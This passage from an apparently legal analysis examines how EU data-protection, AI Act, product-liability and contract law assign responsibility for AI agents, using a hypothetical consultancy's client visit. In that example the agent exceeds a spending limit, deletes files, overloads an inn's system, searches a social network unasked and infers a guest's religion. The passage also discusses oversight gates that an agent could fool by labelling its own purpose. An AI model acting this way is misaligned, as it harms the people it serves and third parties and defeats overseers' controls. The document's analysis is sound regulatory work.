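The timing problem is therefore greatest with services that work on the consultancy's behalf, and with joint controllers that have never dealt with each other. A hotel that is a separate controller doesn't need a processor contract, and the consultancy can tell guests beforehand that it passes their details to hotels and restaurants. It should describe these categories of recipient as specifically as possible.

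### The guest list passes through two more agents

Suppose the hotel has no kosher kitchen. The employee's agent searches an online directory and finds an order-writing agent, which turns guest lists into orders that other companies' agents can read. The employee's agent sends it the guest list with everyone's dietary needs. The order-writing agent passes the list to a caterer's agent, which confirms the meals.

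| Hand-over | Role of the recipient | What is missing | Whom the guest can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the hotel platform's agent | Separate controller | Nothing, if the notice covers booking sites | Consultancy, or the platform about its own records |
| To the order-writing agent | Processor or sub-processor | A contract and perhaps an authorisation | Consultancy |
| To the caterer's agent | Separate controller | A notice that covers caterers, and the caterer's own notice to the guests | Consultancy, or the caterer about its own records |

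The company behind the order-writing agent is a processor if it uses the list only to write the order. It's less clear who engaged it. If the agent is the consultancy's tool, as the AEPD sees it, the consultancy engaged a processor without a contract. If the agent provider built the directory into its product, it's more accurate to say the provider engaged a sub-processor without the consultancy's authorisation. The list takes the same route in both cases, but a different company is responsible for the missing document.

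The caterer sells meals, so it is a separate controller, like the taxi firm in the Board's guidelines. It has to inform the guests itself because it got their data from someone else. But it didn't need their names, since an order for one kosher meal on Tuesday would have been enough.

If a guest asks the consultancy who received the data, it must normally name the recipients, not just list categories of recipient. The EDPB cites a 2023 ruling about Austria's postal service (C-154/21), in which the CJEU held that people are entitled to know the recipients' actual identities. The controller may give categories instead if it cannot identify the recipients or if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A consultancy that kept no logs might argue that it cannot identify them. That argument should fail, because otherwise organisations would benefit from keeping poor records, and because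 the EDPB expects controllers to be able to retrieve the names in principle.

If the guest asks for deletion, the consultancy must tell every recipient about the request unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. It can tell the order-writing company to delete the list, but it has no contract obliging the company to help. The caterer is a controller, so it decides for itself whether it still has a reason to keep the data, such as an unpaid bill.

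The guest could also write directly to the caterer, but only if they knew it was involved. Ireland's Data Protection Commission observes in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that people who write to an agent's user are "likely to have no knowledge" of the agent. It also reports that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that agents could read, and have now promised not to. Those promises protect the guest's email from being used for training, but the guest still wouldn't know who has a copy.

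### Approved services and a check on every request

The AEPD recommends a catalogue of approved services that gives each one's version and its reliability for particular kinds of work. The catalogue prevents the agent from calling a service that the model has made up. In *From Rights to Runtime*, Navaie would add the data each service receives, the region where it operates, how long it keeps the data and how people can exercise their rights.

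A list of processors solves the authorisation problem if the consultancy has approved the list and every processor on it has a contract. To verify a processor's guarantees, the controller can rely on certificates, audit reports and information from its main processor, but the EDPB says it must check more thoroughly if the risk is high. A consultancy with 20 staff will probably accept its agent provider's list without changes. The provider then chooses the recipients in practice, although the law treats that choice as the consultancy's.

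The list controls who receives data, but not which data they receive. Navaie therefore proposes a gate, software that checks every request before it leaves the organisation. It checks whether the use is compatible with the declared purpose, whether the recipient needs each item of data, and whether the rules permit this recipient and region. It then lets the request through, removes some of the data or blocks the request, and records the result. If no rule covers a request, the gate blocks it.

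Suppose the consultancy's rule for client visits allows the hotel platform to receive names, dates and room types within the EU, and requires the gate to remove telephone numbers.

| What the agent tries to send | Result |
|---|---|
| Names, dates and room types to the hotel platform | The gate sends everything |
| The same, with telephone numbers | The gate removes the numbers and sends the rest |
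| The same, with dates of birth | The gate blocks the request, because the rule does not mention them |
| The guest list to the order-writing agent | The gate blocks the request, because there is no rule for this recipient |

This gate would have stopped both hand-overs in the kosher meal example. But it checks only the names of data fields, so a permitted field called "room type" could still contain the words "near the kosher kitchen, for Mr Levy". The AEPD suggests using small language models and other filters to detect sensitive data in transit, although these can also make mistakes.

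The gate also works only if the stated purpose is true. If the agent could declare its own purpose, it could label the search on the social network "client visit". The purpose should therefore come from the person who started the task or from ordinary software. In the IAPP article, Navaie similarly proposes that the platform should be able to inspect the agent's goal and should check any attempt to widen it. The platform could then block the change, ask for fresh consent or refer the matter to a person.

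The consultancy's gate can't control where a list goes once it has left. The order-writing company would need its own gate, and the consultancy could require one only by contract.

Navaie presents the gate in an opinion piece that includes an outline of a short program. He recommends first running the gate in the background without blocking anything, then using it on part of the traffic, and switching it on fully once delays and wrongly blocked requests meet set targets. These are sensible conditions for a trial, but they do not show how well the gate would work on real tasks.

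### Keys and logs

An agent needs digital credentials, such as passwords or access keys, to open a mailbox or make a booking. If it uses an employee's password, it can do everything the employee can. Under the Council of Europe's draft, as Rijo describes it, each agent would get only the credentials its task requires, and the organisation could revoke them immediately. Permission to read data would be separate from permission to change, send or delete it.

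For the client visit, the agent could have one key for reading messages about the visit and another for sending bookings to the hotel platform. Both would expire after the visit. The AEPD also recommends that agents verify each other's identity and not pass on their privileges, except in flows the organisation has defined beforehand. The order-writing agent would then receive at most a guest list and would have no access to the mailbox.

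With a verified identity, the caterer would also know whose guests it is cooking for and whom to contact after a data breach. Many of the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented are far from having one. The identity should point to the consultancy, not the employee, because otherwise every service could build a profile of the employee. The AEPD wants to prevent such profiling with one-time tokens.

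But a verified identity does not establish a company's role or its legal ground for processing data. Navaie wants the log to record each step's tool, data, purpose, legal ground, region and outcome, and to link this record to a map of the parties' roles. For example, an entry might show that the agent sent eight names to the hotel platform because of the instruction "Organise the visit", with legitimate interests as the legal ground. He notes that the same log could help meet the AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems.

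Such a log would let the consultancy quickly answer the guest's question about recipients. However, an entry naming a legal ground doesn't show that the ground applies. If the software enters "legitimate interests" next to every request, nobody has weighed the guests' interests against the consultancy's. The consultancy should weigh them beforehand for each kind of disclosure, so that the log can refer to its assessment. The software would also repeat any error in the map of roles with every task. In Navaie's own example, a payment gateway is a processor, but it might be a controller under the Board's reasoning about banks.

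To limit what these logs reveal about the guests, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* suggests research on layered logs with selective disclosure. An authority could then establish, without seeing the guests' names, that the agent had sent them to the order-writing company. The paper sensibly proposes judging such logs by whether people can answer the questions they are entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal information.

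The AEPD proposes a simpler measure for components that serve many activities, such as a language model. The component would record only the source and type of each request, and the controller would keep the content in a separate log for each activity. This would also reduce the correspondence that accumulates at the model's host.

### Terms that a service accepts by connecting

Companies could write standing terms that a service must accept before any agent sends it data, instead of negotiating with each service. The terms could define the service's role, limit how long it keeps the data and ban it from training models on the data. In the IAPP article, Navaie recommends contracts that require services to log each request and provide an interface for deleting data. He also wants processors to announce a new sub-processor when the change occurs, not in a quarterly email. Where a service's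 role can vary, the contract would contain a fixed rule for determining it, and the software would apply the same rule.

The GDPR allows processor contracts in electronic form. The European Commission's standard clauses from 2021 contain an optional provision that lets other companies join an existing contract, but only if all the parties agree. This condition is the main obstacle, because the consultancy cannot approve a company it has never heard of, and letting the agent agree on its behalf would be risky. The AEPD warns that an agent might enter into contracts or give consent by mistake or because of an attack.

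A membership scheme would be more realistic. Its operator would check each service, publish the members' names and announce new members in advance. The consultancy could approve the membership list and remove any service it did not trust. Its agent might then choose among 500 services instead of five, but still only from the list. The consultancy might be able to rely largely on the operator's checks for names and travel dates, but this would be harder to justify for health data, because the EDPB expects more verification when the risk is high.

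### Could the maker of a protocol be a joint controller?

Agents from different companies can work together only if they share a protocol, a common format for finding each other and exchanging messages. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect models with tools, and Google published Agent2Agent in 2025 for communication between agents. A company that publishes a protocol doesn't receive the personal data that agents exchange through it. It might still be a joint controller, because under the *IAB Europe* ruling a trade association could be one for data it never accessed directly.

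The argument for joint control is that a protocol can influence both what agents exchange and how. It might require every request to identify the user, or let a message include a deadline for deletion. Its maker may also have an interest in the exchange, since a company that sells agents benefits when more services can connect to them. Bristows observes that courts and authorities tend to assign control to whoever can best protect people, and suggests that joint control could extend to intermediaries. A protocol's maker could improve protection for the users of many agents by changing the protocol once.

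But IAB Europe's standard was about particular personal data, whereas a general protocol, like email, carries a guest list the same way it carries a weather report. IAB Europe could also suspend members that broke its rules, while the publisher of an open format usually can't stop anyone from using it. The publisher may want to sell more agents, but that isn't the purpose for which anyone records a guest's dietary needs.

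These objections are convincing for a company that only publishes a format, but much weaker for the operator of a membership scheme that writes binding rules about personal data, excludes members that break them and has a commercial interest in the exchange. Such an operator could be a joint controller for the data its rules prescribe, such as the identity of each agent's user. Because the Court limits responsibility by stage of processing, the operator would not automatically be responsible for what the caterer later does with the guest list.

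Binding rules on deletion and a power to exclude bad services would help the guests, but they would also bring the operator closer to joint control. A cautious company might therefore prefer to publish a bare format and leave safety to others. Authorities could reduce this incentive by stating which operations the operator would be responsible for.

### What the agent loses

The AEPD recommends following, as a minimum, the "Rule of 2" from cybersecurity. An agent should not combine three abilities without human supervision: handling information from untrusted sources, accessing sensitive information and acting automatically. The consultancy's agent does all three when it reads messages from outsiders, opens calendars and sends out guest lists. To follow the rule, the consultancy would have to remove one of these abilities or have an employee approve certain steps.

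Browne and colleagues doubt that people can approve actions fast enough to keep pace with agents that make many small decisions a minute. Navaie notes that automatic checks also delay each request, and that a check that breaks down can either stop legitimate work or let everything through. He suggests fallbacks, such as letting the agent read but not send data until the check works again.

The greatest drawback is that the agent has fewer choices. If the consultancy has approved five caterers and none of them cooks kosher food, the agent has to stop and ask, even if it could find a suitable caterer in seconds. An agent that can use only services its owner already knows is also less useful for unfamiliar tasks, where people need the most help.

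The consultancy can avoid much of this loss by letting the agent search freely but restricting what it discloses. The agent could ask 50 unknown caterers, without identifying anyone, whether they can deliver one kosher meal on Tuesday. Caterers that could not link the request to a user would have no data protection role, so the agent would need an approved recipient only when a name had to leave the consultancy. This does not work for translating a guest's letter, because the service has to read it. If no approved service knows the language, the agent has to wait until someone at the consultancy approves one that does.

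## Which duties and liabilities arise outside data protection law?

An AI agent can do damage without misusing personal data. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine at the offices of the Wall Street Journal. The model lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Suppose three things go wrong during the client visit. The agent books a non-refundable hotel for €9,000, although the employee set a limit of €6,000. While tidying the consultancy's files, it deletes a folder of technical drawings. It also sends a small inn so many requests that the inn's booking system fails for an evening. Nobody can claim compensation for these losses under the GDPR, because they don't result from unlawful processing of personal data. Deleting the folder could have been a data breach if it had held personnel files, but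 the drawings contain no personal data.

The GDPR also imposes few duties on a model developer that only supplies the model. If the agent provider runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the developer is neither controller nor processor for the client visit. The developer has duties for any personal data it used in training, but the GDPR does not require it to make the model less likely to delete folders or guess a guest's religion.

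### Three roles in the AI Act

In *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu (2026) calls the AI Act a product safety regulation, whereas the GDPR protects a fundamental right directly. The AI Act's roles therefore depend on who puts a model or system on the market and who uses it, rather than who decides why to process data. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents, although the Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary".

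The model developer, as the provider of a general-purpose model, must document the model, inform the companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If the model is among the most capable, it may be classed as posing systemic risk, and the Commission can consider its autonomy and use of tools when deciding this. If it is classed this way, the developer must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises such models.

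These duties apply regardless of who controls a particular task, so they fill part of the gap in the GDPR, but they mainly concern very large risks. Developers of such models who sign a voluntary code of practice must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Smaller harms, such as an expensive hotel booking, are not on that scale. The cyberattack category is closer to what agents have already done, such as the intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal. In November 2026 the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

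Under the EU AI Act, the agent provider is the provider of an AI system, and the consultancy is a deployer. A private person who uses an agent at home is not a deployer, because the Act's definition leaves out personal, non-professional use.

Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply only if the system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products, or if its intended use falls within one of eight areas, including employment, education and access to essential services. Nannini and colleagues point out that the same technology can be high-risk in one use and not in another. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk, while one that manages email and books travel normally has to meet only transparency rules. Since August 2026, the provider of such an agent must design it so that people who deal with it directly learn that it is an AI system,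 unless this is obvious. The innkeeper might then know that the messages came from an AI system, but the Act does not address the lost bookings.

If the consultancy used an agent to choose between job applicants, much more would apply. The agent provider would have to manage risks, test the system, document it and assess its conformity with the Act before selling it. It would also have to make human oversight possible, including a way to stop the agent safely. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the amended Act, sets out the deployer's duties in Article 26. The consultancy would have to:

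- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- give the job of overseeing the agent to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell its workers before it uses the agent on them.

Under the AI Act, the provider's instructions must describe the system's limitations and foreseeable risks, and the deployer must use that information in its data protection impact assessment. Under the GDPR alone, a controller must assess a product whose workings it often cannot inspect. The AI Act improves on this by requiring the company that has the information to document it.

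However, the high-risk rules are not in force yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the eight areas and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). A system already on the market on the relevant date will come under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. Providers of recruitment agents therefore have some reason to launch before the rules apply and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

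### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system it did not build if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. For example, if the consultancy bought its agent for office work and now has it rank 200 job applicants, the consultancy becomes the provider and must document the system and assess its conformity.

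The GDPR has a similar rule for processors that start making a controller's decisions. That rule moves duties to a supplier that oversteps its role, whereas Article 25 of the AI Act can move them to a customer, and a customer with 20 staff can hardly document how a language model works.

The Act therefore requires the original provider to help the new provider. The 2026 amendment specifies that this includes supplying enough technical documentation for the new provider to check compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has "clearly specified" that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

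That exception gives agent providers a strong reason to forbid high-risk uses, because doing so can both keep their product out of the high-risk category and release them from the duty to help a customer who ignores the prohibition. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 limit the first advantage. *Regulating AI Agents* reports that a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer is not enough if other material presents those uses as feasible. It would be sensible to apply the same standard to the duty to help. Blocking the ranking of applicants in the software is useful, but a provider that merely forbids it in the terms while advertising it on the website should still have to help its customers.

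It is also uncertain what happens when nobody consciously changes the purpose. An employee might tell the agent to "fill the vacancy by March", and the agent might rank applicants as one of its steps. The consultancy would probably have changed the purpose, because its employee used an office agent for recruitment. As under the GDPR, choosing the goal makes the consultancy responsible for a use it may not have had in mind.

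Tool providers have no role of their own in the AI Act. *Regulating AI Agents* describes this as perhaps the hardest form of the "many hands problem", because an agent's abilities and risks depend so much on its tools. The Act instead requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with each supplier of a model, tool or service that the system uses, covering the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Since the amendment, authorities can fine companies that breach this duty.

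This has the same timing problem as the GDPR's processor contracts. An agent that discovers a background-checking service while screening applicants has no time to wait for a written agreement, so a provider that wants to comply has to restrict a high-risk agent to suppliers that have already signed one.

### Agents that change after the check

The AI Act is based on the assumption that a provider can assess a system before selling it and that the assessment will stay valid. The provider must reassess the system if a later change that was not foreseen in the assessment affects its compliance or intended purpose. Agents make this difficult because they store new facts in memory, receive access to new tools and may switch to a newer model, and each of these can alter what an agent does without anyone redesigning it.

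Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The Act lets a provider describe planned changes in its first assessment, so a provider could let a recruitment agent learn each manager's preferred interview times but not change how it ranks applicants. The provider would need records showing that the agent had stayed within those limits. Such an agent can in principle comply, but one that rewrites its own working methods from experience probably cannot.

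*Regulating AI Agents* makes the more basic criticism that the Act classifies a system by its intended use, although an agent's risks also depend on its permissions and surroundings. If the consultancy raises its agent's spending limit from €6,000 to €60,000, the possible loss is ten times larger but the agent's legal category stays the same. Some of the tests for high-risk systems also fit agents badly. Accuracy is easy to measure for a program that sorts images, but an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local policy, and there may be no single correct decision to measure it against.

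The two criticisms apply to different agents. For the recruitment agent, which will be subject to the strict duties, the practical obstacle is traceability. For the agent arranging travel for the client visit, the problem is classification, since it would remain outside the high-risk rules even if its actions were perfectly traceable. The GDPR does better here in one respect, because it applies to each operation on personal data regardless of the product's intended purpose. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose shifting oversight to the software that coordinates an agent's work, because interactions between several agents can create risks that none of them poses alone. That would at least direct attention to where the permissions are set.

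The Act also provides no compensation. Anyone can complain to the authority that supervises the market, but *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act contains no right to sue. The competent authority depends on the product. The amendment generally makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising an agent if the company or group that developed the agent also developed its model, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. National authorities supervise most other agents, as well as ordinary business customers such as the consultancy.

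Companies with duties under both the AI Act and the GDPR are still waiting for official advice on combining them. Bertuzzi and Brandstätter (2025), in *Guidelines on EU AI Act and GDPR interplay ready early next year*, reported that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) would issue joint guidelines early in 2026. In an opinion on the proposed amendment, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises the EU's own institutions, expected them "later this year". In June, IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) suggested that a draft could come soon and a final version by the end of the year. No draft appeared to have been published by early December.

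### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) provides compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product under the 1985 directive it replaces. The new directive expressly includes software, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud, but exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially.

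Liability does not depend on fault. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts must consider how the product's ability to learn after its release affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes. It is therefore a weak defence for an agent provider to argue that nobody told the agent to delete anything.

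#### Who can be sued

The main defendant is the manufacturer, which for an agent is the agent provider. A component's manufacturer is also liable if the component made the product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. A language model inside an agent fits this description well. If a flaw in the model causes the agent to delete files, an injured person can sue the model developer, even though the developer was never a controller or processor. If both companies are liable, the person can claim the full amount from either.

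If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can also seek compensation from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Distributors and some online marketplaces can be liable if no such company can be found. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. Using a product does not make a business its manufacturer, so the directive would not apply to the consultancy.

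It is harder to say whether a tool that the agent finds by itself counts as part of the agent. It may not, because according to the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a component just by making it technically possible to connect one. But a claimant could argue that an agent is defective if it connects to any unknown service without checking it.

#### Which damage counts

The directive protects only natural persons, and only against certain kinds of damage. These are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Suppose the woman who organised the family reunion asks her agent to sort the pictures, and it deletes 20 years of family photographs. Here is how the directive would treat her losses and those from the client visit:

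| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Her deleted photographs | Yes | They are private data, and the cost of restoring them counts |
| Her laptop, used at home and at work, which the agent makes unusable | Probably | The directive excludes property only if its use is exclusively professional |
| The consultancy's deleted drawings | No | A company cannot claim, and the data were professional |
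| The extra €3,000 for the hotel | No | This is a purely financial loss |
| The inn's lost bookings | No | This is also a purely financial loss |
| The record of a guest's religion | No | An infringement of privacy is not enough by itself |

She can claim €400 if a specialist can restore the photographs for that price. The old directive excluded property damage below €500, but the new one has no such threshold. If she has a free backup, she probably has no loss to claim for.

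The directive and the GDPR therefore overlap very little. The directive covers the photographs, the GDPR covers the religious inference, and neither covers the hotel bill. The directive is therefore a useful addition for private individuals but almost irrelevant to a business whose agent makes an expensive mistake.

#### How proof becomes easier

The woman cannot see why the agent deleted her photographs, and the provider probably holds the logs. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. If the provider refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned during normal use or did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.

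Breaches of the AI Act's safety requirements can therefore help a claimant, even though the Act provides no compensation. If an attacker used a recruitment agent to destroy someone's private files, and the agent lacked the required protection against outside attacks, the owner of the files would not have to prove separately that the agent was defective.

In very technical cases where proof remains excessively difficult despite the disclosure, the court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided that the claimant shows they are likely. The provider can rebut all of these presumptions. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. Agent providers will probably try to use it, but they will find this hard for a known type of failure, because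 companies and researchers have been describing unpredictable agents for years.

The provider can't avoid liability through its terms of service, since the directive forbids contracts that exclude or limit it. A clause that makes users responsible for everything their agent does would not defeat the woman's claim.

### The missing rules on fault

The innkeeper still cannot sue anyone under any of these laws. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault, including those against organisations that use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, would have presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it has since done so.

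Whether the consultancy has to pay the inn therefore depends on national law. French law compensates financial loss caused by carelessness fairly generously. German law generally compensates it only if the defendant also damaged something such as property or broke a law meant to protect the victim. The innkeeper would also have to show what the consultancy did wrong, for example that it set no limit on how often the agent could repeat a request.

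The proposal would have helped the innkeeper only a little. An AI travel agent is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied, and the proposal would not have changed which losses national law compensates. Its withdrawal matters more to people who suffer discrimination from a high-risk system and need evidence from the company that used it.

### Who is bound by what an agent buys?

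In law, an *agent* is a person authorised to make contracts on behalf of someone else, the principal. Software isn't a person, so an AI agent is not an agent in this sense. Courts have usually treated automated systems as their users' means of communication. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in a 2012 case about an online flight booking that the person or company using a computer system makes the declaration, not the system. The court also interpreted the declaration as a human recipient would understand it, not as the software processed it.

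On this approach the consultancy has to pay the hotel €9,000, because its agent placed the order with the consultancy's payment details and the hotel didn't know about the €6,000 limit. The rules on human agents usually lead to the same result. A principal who makes it look as if someone has authority generally can't rely on a private instruction to the contrary.

This is a reasonable way to divide the risk between buyer and seller, because the consultancy could have enforced the limit through the payment card and the hotel could not. *Acting with AI* proposes holding users liable only for commitments they controlled or knowingly approved. That rule works better between the user and the agent provider, because if it also applied against sellers, no hotel could safely accept an agent's booking.

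#### The UN's model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has legal force only where a state enacts it. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what the automated system did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

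Under the model law, the other side also may not rely on an action if the person who used the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, this. A €9,000 bill for eight guests looks expensive but plausible, so the hotel could rely on it. If the agent booked 800 rooms for eight named guests, the hotel should notice that something was wrong.

When both sides use software, it is less clear whose knowledge counts. In April 2017, after a fault in the currency platform Quoine's software, a program belonging to the trading firm B2C2 sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades, but Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 in 2020. A majority held that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's at the time of writing the program, because the program could only do what it was written to do.

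That reasoning doesn't apply well to a language model, because nobody at the hotel platform wrote a rule about 800 rooms and the company that trained the model had never heard of the hotel. The model law's test of what the other side should have known is easier to apply, because a court can ask whether a careful hotel would have programmed a check for absurd orders.

#### Getting the money back

The consultancy may try to recover the extra €3,000 from its agent provider. It would have to show that the provider broke their contract, and business software contracts often cap liability at one year's fees. If the consultancy pays €100 a month, it would recover at most €1,200 under such a cap and bear at least €1,800 itself.

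A consumer has more protection, because EU law normally lets someone who buys goods online withdraw from the contract within 14 days without giving a reason. But this right does not cover hotel rooms for specific dates or goods made to order. If the woman's agent ordered 40 plain T-shirts for the reunion in the wrong size, she could send them back, but she would have to keep them if it had the wrong date printed on them.

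She might also have a claim against the agent provider, because EU law requires digital services for consumers to match the contract and to work as consumers can reasonably expect. She could ask the provider to fix the agent or reduce the price, or she could end the contract. Depending on national law, she may also be able to claim the cost of the T-shirts. A court may disregard a standard term that unfairly puts every risk on her.

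### English and American law

In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published for consultation a draft statement on liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales. The draft starts from the position that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot be liable. Employers are liable for wrongs that their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong, but this rule applies only when a person committed the wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the innkeeper would have to show that the consultancy itself was negligent or broke a contract.

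This differs from the CJEU's approach to compensation under the GDPR, where the law presumes the company's fault and the company cannot excuse itself by showing that an employee disobeyed. English law also protects private people less than EU law does. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes liability without fault for defective products, but it was written for goods and probably does not cover software that a customer uses online. In England, the woman with the deleted photographs would then need to prove negligence, whereas under the new directive she would only need to prove a defect. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, has been reviewing the Act.

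American law let software form purchase contracts before language models existed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. A federal law from 2000 also upholds such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

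The 1999 Act also lets a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent avoid the effect of the error, if the system gave no chance to correct it and the person reports it promptly. The drafters were thinking of someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. The rule does not help someone whose own agent makes the mistake.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to establish liability under some other law, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that others were also at fault. Arguing that nobody could have foreseen what an agent would do is often nearly the same as arguing that it acted by itself, but foreseeability requires evidence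 about the risks the defendant knew of and the tests it ran.

In July 2024 a federal judge in California also applied the idea of agency to a software supplier, allowing a job applicant to pursue discrimination claims against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. The judge accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly delegated part of their hiring decisions to it. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. But it distinguishes a supplier that performs a delegated function from one that merely sells a tool, and would make the former directly answerable to the person its software rejected. The GDPR's processor role involves a similar delegation but leaves most of the duties with the customer.

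### Which regime reaches which party

The GDPR is included for comparison.

| Regime | Party it reaches | For what harm | At what stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Controllers and processors | Damage from unlawful processing of personal data | Before, during and after the processing |
| AI Act: rules for models | Model developer | Mainly large-scale risks; no compensation | Before release and while the model is on the market |
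| AI Act: transparency | Mainly the agent provider | People not knowing that they are dealing with AI; no compensation | Design and use, since August 2026 |
| AI Act: high-risk systems | Agent provider and deployer | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights; no compensation | Before sale and during use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Product Liability Directive | Agent provider; model developer, if the model is a defective component; importers and some others | Injury, damage to property and loss of private data | After the damage, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
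| National law on fault | Anyone whose carelessness caused the damage | Depends on the country; often not purely financial loss | After the damage |
| Contract with a seller | Deployer or private user | The price of an unwanted purchase | From the moment the agent places the order |
| Contract with the agent provider | Agent provider | The customer's own losses, often up to a cap | After the agent fails |
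| California's bar on the autonomy defence | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Any harm for which another law allows a claim | During the court case |

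## Which changes to the roles have been proposed, and would they work?

The AI Act, product liability and contract law do not settle who is responsible for the two hardest steps of the client visit. The agent recorded a guest's religion, and it searched a social network although nobody had asked it to. Lawyers, academics and regulators have suggested four changes that might help. The law could presume that the companies behind an agent are joint controllers, divide duties according to what each company can do, limit what people may delegate to an agent, or impose duties directly on product makers.

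### Presuming joint control

Under such a presumption, the agent provider, the deployer and any intermediary would count as joint controllers unless they proved otherwise. Bristows considers joint control among these parties possible, because regulators and the CJEU took a similar approach to online advertising. The ICO's view of closed models also supports this. Each party would have duties only for the stages it influences, as in *Fashion ID*, so the hotel platform would not be responsible for what the consultancy's agent keeps in its memory.

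Presuming that the agent provider is a joint controller would help by shifting the burden of proof. A guest who wants to show joint control currently needs evidence of the provider's purposes and its influence on the processing, and the provider holds most of that evidence. Under the presumption, the provider would have to produce it.

But the law would also have to define what counts as proof to the contrary. In the Court's rulings, every joint controller had a purpose of its own. If a provider could rebut the presumption by showing that it only runs the agent for a fee, the presumption would not cover an ordinary business subscription. If it couldn't, the law would turn ordinary processors into controllers, and each would need its own legal ground for every email the agent reads. Bobek's warning that nobody is responsible if everyone is would then apply more strongly than it did to the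 Like button, because an agent may add intermediaries in the middle of a task. A position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Überlegungen zur Verbesserung und Vereinfachung der EU-Datenschutzgrundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2025), calls for revising joint responsibility and extending Article 25 to manufacturers.

### Dividing duties by what each party can do

Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its ability to prevent harm. The organisation that uses the agent would remain primarily responsible, but its suppliers would also have duties for the risks they influence.

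British financial regulation offers two ways of reaching suppliers: through contracts and through direct supervision. The Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource IT to make sure the supplier reports important developments, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering special terms to financial customers. Under a separate regime dating from 2025, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier is supervised directly and must assess itself every year, test scenarios and rehearse incidents.

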